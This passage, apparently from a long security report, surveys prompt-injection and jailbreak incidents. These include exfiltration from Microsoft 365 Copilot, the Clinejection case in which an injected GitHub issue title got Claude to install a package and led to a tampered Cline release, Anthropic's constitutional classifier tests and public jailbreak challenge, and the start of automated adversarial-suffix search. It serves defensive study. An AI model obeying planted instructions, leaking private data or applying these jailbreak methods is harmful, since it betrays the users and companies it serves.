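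Varonis's published example steals only the subject line of an email, but subject lines sometimes contain one-time login codes. SearchLeak suits this kind of theft better than EchoLeak because the attacker has some control over the timing. Someone who already had an employee's password for another service could trigger a login code and send the link before the code expired. With EchoLeak, the attacker had to wait until the employee asked Copilot a suitable question.

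Varonis also lists meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans among the data at risk. They are at risk because Copilot searches with the employee's permissions, but the published example does not extract any of them.

Opinions on severity differed here too. Varonis writes that Microsoft labeled the flaw critical, its highest rating. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) notes that Microsoft's numerical score was only 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click. Both can be true because Microsoft assigns the label and the number separately. The score may understate the practical risk a little, because employees learn to look for suspicious domains and this link had a trustworthy one.

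Varonis recommends cleaning the reply as the browser displays it, before any image can load. It also advises companies to check their lists of approved domains for any that will fetch an address supplied by a user, since these can pass data to an outsider.

### More ways out of Copilot

That advice proved difficult to follow completely. Cato AI Labs, part of the network company Cato Networks, found three more zero-click attacks and reported them to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published in December, describes them. All three began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary request. The table draws on a Russian news report, Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, for details of how the data left.

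| Way out | What Copilot did | What sent the data to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Put private data into an image's address | The browser loaded the image through Bing |
| Saved file | Saved a file to the employee's storage with the data inside a link | Microsoft's background software followed the link, one to eight minutes after the conversation ended |
| Program code | Ran code in a sandbox, an isolated environment | The code contacted the attacker's server directly |

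SearchLeak had used Bing as a relay only weeks before Cato's first report. The published accounts do not make clear whether the new attack used the same Bing feature, but Microsoft evidently had not blocked every route through Bing.

The saved file is the hardest of the three to anticipate. The employee never opened it and no web page displayed it, so cleaning up Copilot's replies would have made no difference. The sandbox case is also worrying, because Microsoft's documentation stated that the environment blocked outgoing network traffic. A customer who relied on that to decide what Copilot could safely read would have been wrong. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates Microsoft's patches to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

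Email can also leak data without going to an outsider. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) discusses an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. The message could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened it, their email program would request those images and send the attacker whatever data the agent had put in the image addresses. An address has room for only a line or two of text, but the agent could include a link that let anyone who had it download a whole document from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage.

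This weakens the case for human confirmation as Salesforce now applies it. A company has to decide which actions are risky enough to need approval, and it will naturally exempt the ones that look internal. Whether each exemption is safe then depends on what other software does with the result.

Willison called ForcedLeak a classic case of the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Vendors have concentrated on removing the last of these, but the record since 2025 suggests that this is hard to do in an office assistant, whose purpose is to produce links, files and messages. The restrictions were still worth having because each made an attack more complicated. Varonis needed three weaknesses at once, whereas Noma had mainly needed one expired domain. But a company cannot assume that it has found every way for data to leave, so it should also limit what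 the agent can read while it handles a stranger's text. Some designs go further and separate the model that reads such text from the one that acts.

In response to ForcedLeak, BeyondMachines advised companies not to enable AI agents at all. That may be reasonable for a small firm that receives ten enquiries a week, since an employee can read them in a few minutes. A firm that receives thousands would lose much more without an agent, and could get most of the protection by having the agent sort enquiries without access to other customers' records.

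### Have criminals used these attacks?

No published evidence shows that criminals stole data with any of these flaws. Microsoft marked ShareLeak as not exploited, according to a vulnerability listing from STAR Labs (2026). ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes SearchLeak as a research demonstration with no reports of active exploitation. Cato knew of no attacks that used ReLeak.

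These statements are limited evidence that no attacks took place. Cato and Varonis cannot see inside other companies' Microsoft accounts, so an attack could have happened without their knowing. Microsoft and Salesforce are better placed to look, but the public accounts do not describe what they searched for or how far back. The Instagram thefts came to light partly because people lost their accounts and complained. A ForcedLeak theft would have been harder to notice, because the customer list would have stayed in place and the employee would have seen only an answer about a lead, perhaps with an odd remark about colours.

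Criminals also had little opportunity to exploit the flaws after they became public. Microsoft repaired ShareLeak three months before Capsule described it, and Salesforce was enforcing its address list before Noma published. Anyone trying to copy these attacks after reading about them would have needed to find a variation that still worked. PipeLeak may be an exception, since Salesforce announced its new default only after the story appeared.

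The STAR Labs page also lists a forecast for ShareLeak from EPSS, a statistical system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a published flaw. In August 2026 the forecast was a 1.4 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than for about 70 per cent of catalogued flaws. This figure is particularly hard to interpret because ShareLeak affected an online service that the vendor had already patched for everyone.

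There is firmer evidence that people are trying indirect injection elsewhere. The web scan and the Google measurement that Damianakis and Psounis cite both found planted instructions on public pages. Neither study counted the agents that followed the instructions or measured the data leaked as a result, so they don't show how often the technique succeeds.

A company that used the affected products can check its own records for some signs of past attacks. For SearchLeak, Varonis suggests looking for Copilot search links that contain HTML or instructions to put data into an image's address. ThaiCERT also suggests looking for unusual connections to Bing's image service. For ForcedLeak and PipeLeak, the planted text would have been saved in the lead itself, so searching old Description fields for image tags and for sentences addressed to an assistant could still reveal attempts made before the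 fixes.

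## Cline's issue-sorting bot: from a public bug report to a tampered release

Researchers reported the Salesforce and Microsoft flaws before any known theft. But on 17 February 2026, an intruder published an altered version of Cline, an AI coding tool made by a company also called Cline. The company had been using a language model to sort bug reports, and for seven weeks that winter, this gave anyone who could file a report a possible way to get the credentials needed to publish a release.

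### Why Cline let a model read bug reports

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, a website where software projects store and discuss their work. Each project's code is kept in a repository. If the repository is public, anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue there, usually a bug report.

GitHub also runs automated jobs called workflows. An event, such as a new issue or a set time each night, starts a workflow on a temporary computer. The workflow may test the code, build a new version or upload that version to the registry where users get it. Uploading requires a credential, which the project stores on GitHub as a secret and makes available only to the workflows that need it.

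Busy projects receive more issues than their maintainers can comfortably read, so many now use a model to label issues, spot duplicates and write a first reply. Because the model reads text from strangers while acting on the maintainers' behalf, it is exposed to indirect prompt injection.

Cline added a workflow of this kind on 21 December 2025, using Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for running its Claude models on GitHub. By default, the component runs only for people who have permission to change the project's code. Cline turned this limit off so that the bot could sort reports from anyone. That same month, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a study for the security company Aikido, called the setting "extremely dangerous".

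Cline also gave Claude a shell, a tool for running commands on the temporary computer. Rizwan (2026) concedes in *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident, that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how an attacker could use an issue to tamper with a release. The workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions. Khan wrote a title that resembled an error message from a tool and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Installing a package can automatically run a program inside it, so Claude had no chance to inspect that program first. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic account, and Claude complied every time, though he does not say how many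 times he tried.

An attacker who got this far would have found little to steal. The sorting job's GitHub credential could read the code and edit issues, but not change the code. The only other secret within direct reach was the key to Cline's Anthropic account.

An attacker could get from the sorting job to the job that built Cline's nightly test release because the two shared a GitHub cache. The cache stores components that earlier jobs have downloaded so that later jobs can start faster. A job can't overwrite a cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then save altered ones in their place. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared the excess only once a day, which made this attack much harder.

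At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job would load the altered components and run the attacker's code on a computer with access to the publishing credentials. The job for full releases did not use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly credentials could publish full releases too. The two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension tie a credential to a publisher, and the npm registry, which distributes its command-line program, ties a credential to a package. Cline used the same publisher and the same package for nightly and full releases.

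Only the first step of the attack was prompt injection. The later steps exploited conventional weaknesses in build security, and would have worked the same way if the attacker had got code into the sorting job by other means.

### What the intruder did

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. He got no substantive reply, so he published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun replacing its credentials.

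Cline's nightly release job had failed in an unusual way several times between 31 January and 3 February, and the failures matched traces left by Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate cache attacks. Khan concluded that someone had apparently already altered the cache. He could not tell how they had got in, but he called the sorting bot "the most obvious path". On 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension stores.

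He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old credentials. But it had deleted the wrong npm credential. Staff had checked an npm page that showed no active credentials but did not list the exposed one. Cline maintains that it properly replaced the OpenVSX credential on 9 February, which contradicts part of the email, and it found no unauthorised releases on OpenVSX.

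The intruder used the surviving npm credential to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program at 3.26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The post-mortem and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the security advisory for the release, both describe a new line in the package's settings that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found the main program unchanged. It published a clean version at 11.23 a.m., about eight hours after the altered one.

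The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft also noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts each download as a separate machine, but one person or an automated build server can download a package several times.

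| Step | What Khan showed | Evidence about the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs a command from an issue title | He reproduced it in a copy of the repository | None published |
| The sorting job alters the shared cache | He described it for Cline and had used the technique in research on other projects | Nightly failures matched traces of Cacheract |
| The nightly job exposes the publishing credentials | He inferred it from Cline's workflow files and the registries' rules | Someone obtained a working npm credential, but no published evidence shows how |
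| The stolen credential publishes a release | He did not attempt it | Cline confirmed it |

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found. Khan writes only that this "presumably" happened. The theory is plausible, given the cache failures and the npm credential that later surfaced. But Cline removed the sorting bot eight days before the altered release, so anyone who used the bot to steal the credential must have done so before its removal.

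Cline describes the harm as low and OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk. It is fair to call the actual harm low, though users still received an agent they had not asked for. But the intruder chose what to publish, and could have used the same credential to release a program that stole passwords from developers' computers.

### How well the promptware kill chain fits

In security, a "kill chain" is the sequence of stages in an attack, any of which may give defenders a chance to stop it. Brodt and colleagues proposed a seven-stage version for attacks that start with a prompt, which they call promptware. An attacker can skip or combine stages. Their paper covers incidents up to January 2026, so it does not include Cline. The table applies their stages to the route Khan described.

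| Stage | In the Cline route | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The issue title enters the model's context | Good |
| Privilege escalation, or jailbreaking | Unnecessary if the model is willing to install a package | Skipped |
| Reconnaissance | The attacker reads the public workflow files before writing the issue | Poor, because in the model the prompt explores the system after it has got in |
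| Persistence | Altered components wait in the cache for the nightly job | Partial, because they contain program code and not instructions to a model |
| Command and control | None described | Absent |
| Lateral movement | The attack moves from the sorting job to the release job | Partial, because the release job is ordinary build software |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals credentials and publishes a package | Good |

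The kill chain helps explain why an injection into a bot with few permissions could end in a tampered release. A team that only checked whether Claude would obey a malicious issue title would have missed the cache and the nightly credentials, which had excessive permissions. The team could have fixed both without making the model more resistant to injection.

The promptware kill chain fits this attack least well once the attacker's program starts running. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that running code may start a new kill chain unrelated to promptware, and here that would have happened almost immediately. Their defences against persistence include resetting a model's memory and filtering the documents it retrieves, but neither would have cleaned a build cache. Established guidance on securing build systems is more useful here.

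They also found that attacks have grown longer. Their table lists no attacks with four or more stages in 2023, seven in 2024, and 15 in 2025 and January 2026. But most of the 36 entries are researchers' demonstrations, so the trend partly reflects what researchers chose to build and cannot show how many stages criminals usually complete.

### Which fixes would have broken the chain

Removing the bot's shell access would have stopped Khan's attack at the first step. A bot that sorts bug reports needs to read an issue and perhaps some code, then choose a label. Khan advised Cline to let the bot only read files and perform the few GitHub operations its job required. Cline removed the bots altogether, and says any replacement will be read-only, with no shell access.

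Read-only credentials would have helped much less, because the sorting job's credential already could not change the code, and the attack got around this restriction by using the cache. They would have helped in a case that Daelman reproduced in a private copy of Google's repository for Gemini CLI, another AI coding tool. The model there could run only four kinds of command, but one edited issues and another posted comments on them. A planted instruction made the model write secret credentials into the text of an issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. A read-only credential would have stopped the model from publishing the secrets through either command.

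A sorting bot still needs a way to label issues. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) recommends that ordinary code check the model's answer against a fixed list before acting on it. A hostile issue might then get the wrong label, but the model's answer could not trigger anything else.

Separate caches would have cut the link between the sorting job and the release job, even if an attacker fully controlled the sorting job. Cline went further and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. This makes builds slower, but Khan thought a trustworthy release was worth a few extra minutes. He also recommended publishing nightly versions under a different name and identity, so that someone who stole the nightly credentials could tamper only with test releases.

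Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm credentials. GitHub now confirms the release job's identity each time it publishes, so there is no stored npm credential to steal in January and use in February. This would not stop an attacker whose code was running inside the release job when it published, so the cache change still matters. Cline also now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on a management page. That test would have prevented the 17 February release even after the theft.

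### How many projects are exposed

Daelman reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same basic weakness as Cline's, but did not name them or say how many repositories Aikido had examined. Aikido's study cannot show what share of projects are vulnerable, and the company sells a scanner for such flaws. Google fixed the Gemini CLI repository within four days.

Wang and colleagues give a better estimate. They collected 13,392 workflows that used AI components, from 10,792 repositories, and examined whether outsiders' text could reach a model and then influence an action. Their software flagged 519 workflows. After checking each by hand, they judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7 per cent of those collected, spread across 440 repositories. The outsiders' text came from an issue's title or body in 86.5 per cent of cases. The researchers judged exploitability mostly from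 the workflow files and did not attack the live projects, so some workflows may have been harder to exploit than they appeared.

The affected projects included OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the medical imaging software nnU-Net and a mobile security guide from OWASP. Wang and colleagues prioritised 187 previously unknown cases for disclosure, but 102 of the repositories had no private channel for reporting a flaw. The researchers formally reported the other 85, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of them.

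The component a project chose made a large difference:

| Component | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

Claude Code Action refuses outsiders unless a project changes the setting, as Cline did. AI Inference has no such control, so each project must add its own. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI components that Wang and colleagues examined could restrict who triggered them. The difference between Claude Code Action and AI Inference suggests that safe defaults protect many projects whose maintainers would not have added a check themselves. It does not show which component is more dangerous once an attacker gets in, because AI Inference mostly returns text for other software to act on and may not have a shell.

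Outsiders can also reach a project's model through a pull request, a proposed change to the code that many projects have a model review. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on live workflows in temporary repositories, using AI tools from four providers. Each provider's tools failed against at least one serious attack. In the most damaging attacks, the pull request included the kind of file projects use to give their AI tools standing instructions. The model loaded the attacker's file and gave it the same authority as the project's own instructions, before anyone had accepted the change. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run can prevent this, but then the review is no longer automatic.

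Isbarov and colleagues also compared their live results with three simulated security tests. Of the 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub, the best simulation missed ten and the other two missed all 14. This was largely because the simulations did not reproduce where a real build computer stores its credentials. A company that tests its bot only in a simulation could therefore miss a flaw that attackers can exploit in the live system.

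Attackers try to exploit these bots. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for instructions that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to a model. They found 43 attacks, 39 of them in issues, and 17 were aimed at issue-sorting bots. The most common goal was to steal secrets. One attack, from July 2026, targeted Gemini CLI again. The attacker used a hidden note to address the project's duplicate-spotting bot by name and tell it to copy a credential to a place where a later step might reveal it.

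These are attempts, and some were probably researchers' tests. When Nakibly and Babo replayed them against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 per cent. Isbarov and colleagues also believe that leading models increasingly resist instructions in issues and pull requests, though Khan's success with Claude Opus 4.5 is a reason not to rely on this. Removing hidden comments before the model read the text stopped every attack in the replay, but it would not have stopped Khan's, because his instructions were in the issue's visible title, which the survey did not count.

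## Anthropic's public jailbreak test: a guarded chatbot opened to strangers

Installing packages is normal work for a coding model, so Cline's bot broke none of its developer's rules when it installed a stranger's package. But developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making chemical weapons. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and invited the public to get past those refusals.

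### What comes with a rented model

Most deployers rent a model and send it text over the internet. They get the refusals that the developer trained into it and often the developer's filters, which separately check what goes in and what comes out. They also get the weaknesses of both, because they can't retrain the model and usually can't adjust the filters. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers still gets the refusal training but has to supply its own filters.

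If a visitor jailbreaks the lamp shop's bot and gets instructions for making a nerve agent, the shop has to wait for the developer to fix the flaw, although the screenshots will show the shop's name. If a visitor persuades the bot to give an £80 refund without involving a member of staff, the bot has broken only the shop's own rule, which the developer's protections don't cover. DPD's swearing bot is harder to classify, since either DPD or the developer could have set the rule it broke.

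### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because a developer trains a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. In one attack, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction looked harmless, so the model followed it. A refusal was then unlikely, because refusals rarely follow such openings in the model's training text. When the researchers changed the opening to a plain "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers, which shows that the wording of the opening mattered, and not just the presence of an extra instruction.

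Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities cover more kinds of text than its refusal training does. GPT-4 and Claude had learned to read Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. Their refusal training probably contained few or no Base64 requests. Both models could therefore understand an encoded request but fail to refuse it, even though they would have refused the same request in plain English.

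Attacks built on these two ideas worked on all 32 harmful requests that Wei and colleagues had adapted from the developers' safety tests. They counted any reply that addressed the request as a success, without checking its accuracy. The models are also long out of date, so the success rate is weak evidence about current ones. The explanation has held up better, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a hypothesis and describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood.

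The main families of jailbreak fit the two causes fairly well:

| Family | What the attacker does | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | Gives the model a character, or a story in which the character would answer | Staying in character competes with refusing |
| Encoding or translation | Puts the request into a cipher or a language the model can read | Refusal training covered fewer forms of text |
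| Gradual escalation | Starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one over many messages | Following the conversation competes with refusing, and refusal training included few long conversations |
| Many examples | Fills a long message with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions | Continuing the pattern competes with refusing, and such long messages were probably rare in refusal training |

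The explanation for gradual escalation comes from *Speak Out of Turn* (2024). Wei and colleagues published their two causes before researchers described the many-examples attack, so applying those causes to it is an inference. Attackers also combine attacks from different families, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques a model resists separately can succeed when combined.

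Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because added size does not remove the conflict between a model's objectives and may add abilities that refusal training fails to cover. They argued that protections should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A list of banned words, for example, would miss a request in a cipher that the model can read.

### How Anthropic trained its filters

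Anthropic built its filters out of Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter that checks the user's message and another that checks the reply. Training began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. The list permitted explaining school chemistry, for instance, but not purifying restricted chemicals. Including permitted subjects helped keep the filters from blocking chemistry in general.

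A model without refusal training then wrote requests and replies on both kinds of subject. The researchers made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless requests so that the filters would learn what normal use looks like.

After every token, the output filter estimates P(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), the probability that the complete reply will be harmful given its first k tokens. It stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. The filter has to act before the reply is complete because users see the text as the model writes it, and the system can't undo what they have already seen. In the SearchLeak attack, by contrast, Microsoft's software neutralised Copilot's HTML only after the reply was complete.

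This design addresses both causes Wei and colleagues proposed. The translated and disguised examples widen the range of text the protection covers. Because a filter isn't trained to be helpful, it has no second objective for an attacker to exploit.

### The tests before the public one

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

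One report seemed to show a successful jailbreak, but the cause was a mistake in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a reply. A deployer that adds its own filter could easily make the same mistake, and testing the filter by itself would not reveal it.

The prototype was unusable as a product because it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. The researchers then trained filters that needed less computing power, using a new constitution about chemical weapons that permitted many more subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the study, reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. With only Claude's refusal training to block them, 86 per cent succeeded, and adding the filters cut that to 4.4 per cent.

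The researchers included many of the most effective known attacks and discarded prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training, so the 86 per cent figure does not mean that most jailbreak attempts work. They also tested a sample of the prompts that participants had written against the prototype. About 14 per cent of these succeeded against Claude alone, and the prototype's two filters cut this to 0.5 per cent. The starting rate therefore depended heavily on the choice of prompts, but the filters reduced it greatly in both cases.

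The cheaper filters raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. They also increased the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so a company selling swimming-pool chemicals would probably see more of them than one selling lamps.

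### A week in public

The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Anthropic also gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first level, so more people may have tried.

For five days nobody passed all eight levels. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. The team's method was the only one Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question. The four shared $55,000. They were competing for prizes, so the demonstration gives no evidence of how criminals behave.

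The most successful strategies were familiar. Participants used ciphers, role play, and prompt injection, and replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. The filters made these methods much harder to use successfully but did not make any of them obsolete.

Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real service. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left its filters unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered them. The point about feedback is reasonable for weapons but doesn't apply to most attacks on a company's bot, because a customer who wants a discount, for example, can see in the chat whether the bot has offered one.

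Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The earlier test had revealed such gaps, as nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In a simplified illustration, they assume a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is

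0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 165. That is a good reason to count universal jailbreaks when the danger is a weapon. It is a poor reason when the attacker wants one offensive reply to post online, since a method that works once is then enough.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the original design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered pieces of a request through harmless text, such as a computer program, and had the model reassemble them. Other attackers got the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output filter checked only the reply, so it could not detect what the harmless words stood for.

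These disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions in normal use, but only 49 per cent under one such attack and 32 per cent under another. The researchers found this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Their remedy was a filter that reads the reply together with the question. It needed 50 per cent more computing power, so they looked for a way to use it less often. In the final system, a probe, which is a check that needs very little computing power, examines the model's internal calculations as it writes. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, go on to the larger filter. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the filter 0.45.

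| Design | Filtering cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters (older design) | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and reply together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a large one | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined (final system) | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

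A jailbreak counted as serious if it got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final system, and found one serious jailbreak and no universal one. Outside the paid programme, however, experts using automated tools and substantial effort found universal jailbreaks for the version that used a small filter followed by a large one.

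The reduction in extra computation is the most certain of these results. Anthropic puts the figure at roughly 1 per cent, down from 23.7. The gain in security is less certain because it rests on so few successful attacks. The older design allowed 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7, with about a one in nine chance of one or none. Anthropic also reports an 87 per cent fall in wrongful refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of requests, and the fall from that rate is about a third.

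### What outside testers found

Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, published a comparison of four leading models from different developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

The testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, according to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. In all, they found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They had spent more than $14,200 on each of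 the other two models without finding any. A deployer's choice of developer therefore matters a great deal for this kind of attack.

FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum, and other tests support that view. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity protections that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in the newer GPT-5.6. Yet the institute found some in every round of testing up to the launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's documentation by Penligent, a security company. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack.

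The two sets of results are compatible because FAR.AI measured a search through known techniques that took fairly little effort, while the institute employed experts with privileged access. Most visitors to a shop's chatbot are closer to the first kind of attacker. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with the leading developers, Davies similarly said attacks had become much harder but still succeeded on every frontier model.

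### When a jailbreak takes the model offline

A jailbreak also affects deployers who had nothing to do with it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its protections and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code to exploit a vulnerability.

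Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script to detect the cutoff, and his access through Anthropic's programming interface ended at 9.59 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Access returned on 1 July.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Even if the company's assessment of its own product is right, its customers lost the model for nearly three weeks. The law firm Steptoe concluded that a business should not let anything critical depend on one model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between the company and the government a fragile truce, so deployers have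 some reason to plan for another interruption.

The model also came back with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the filter blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A deployer that tested its product in early June could therefore find in July that a different model was answering some of its requests.

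### What this is worth to a shop

The filters that Sharma and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues tested cover a few subjects in which a mistake could contribute to mass casualties. Neither group tested whether the filters could keep a bot to a company's policies. The Chevrolet dealer's bot's offer to sell a Tahoe for a dollar falls outside those subjects, so Anthropic's filters would not have been expected to block it. A low jailbreak rate in the developer's documentation is therefore no evidence that a bot will stick to the deployer's price list.

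A shop could in principle train its own filter, since the constitution is written in ordinary language and Anthropic adapted the method to a new set of rules. The filter would work best for rules that someone could apply just by reading the conversation, such as a ban on swearing or on writing computer code. Refunds are harder because whether the lamp shop should refund £80 depends on who is asking and what happened to the order. An improper request can use exactly the same words as a proper one, so a filter strict enough to catch dishonest customers would also turn away honest ones. The £50 limit therefore still belongs in the refund tool's code.

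On subjects that the developer's filters do cover, a deployer's main task is to find out how those filters affect its own customers. A pharmacy or a seller of laboratory supplies should run a few hundred real enquiries through the model before launch and count the refusals. It also needs to decide what a customer sees when the filters block a harmless question, and whether staff can take over the conversation.

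## Adversarial suffixes: attack text found by automated search

The people who beat Anthropic's filters in its public test had to think up their own wording. A program can find such wording if it can measure how close each attempt comes to working. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built such a program in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to find adversarial suffixes, which are usually gibberish. Earlier automated searches rarely worked reliably on models trained to refuse.

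### The score that guides the search

Zou and colleagues had the program search for text that made a particular opening sentence more probable, one that agrees to help and repeats the request. They scored only the start of the reply because a forbidden request has many possible answers, and the attacker may not know any of them. A model that has written such an opening will often go on to answer the request, an effect Wei and colleagues had used when they dictated GPT-4's opening. The target repeats the request because, if it were only a single agreeable word, a string that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also score well.

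The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening:

L = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x)

Here x is everything the model reads, including the system prompt, the request and the suffix, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the opening. The probability of the whole opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The program tries to minimize the loss by changing only the suffix.

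### How the program chooses tokens

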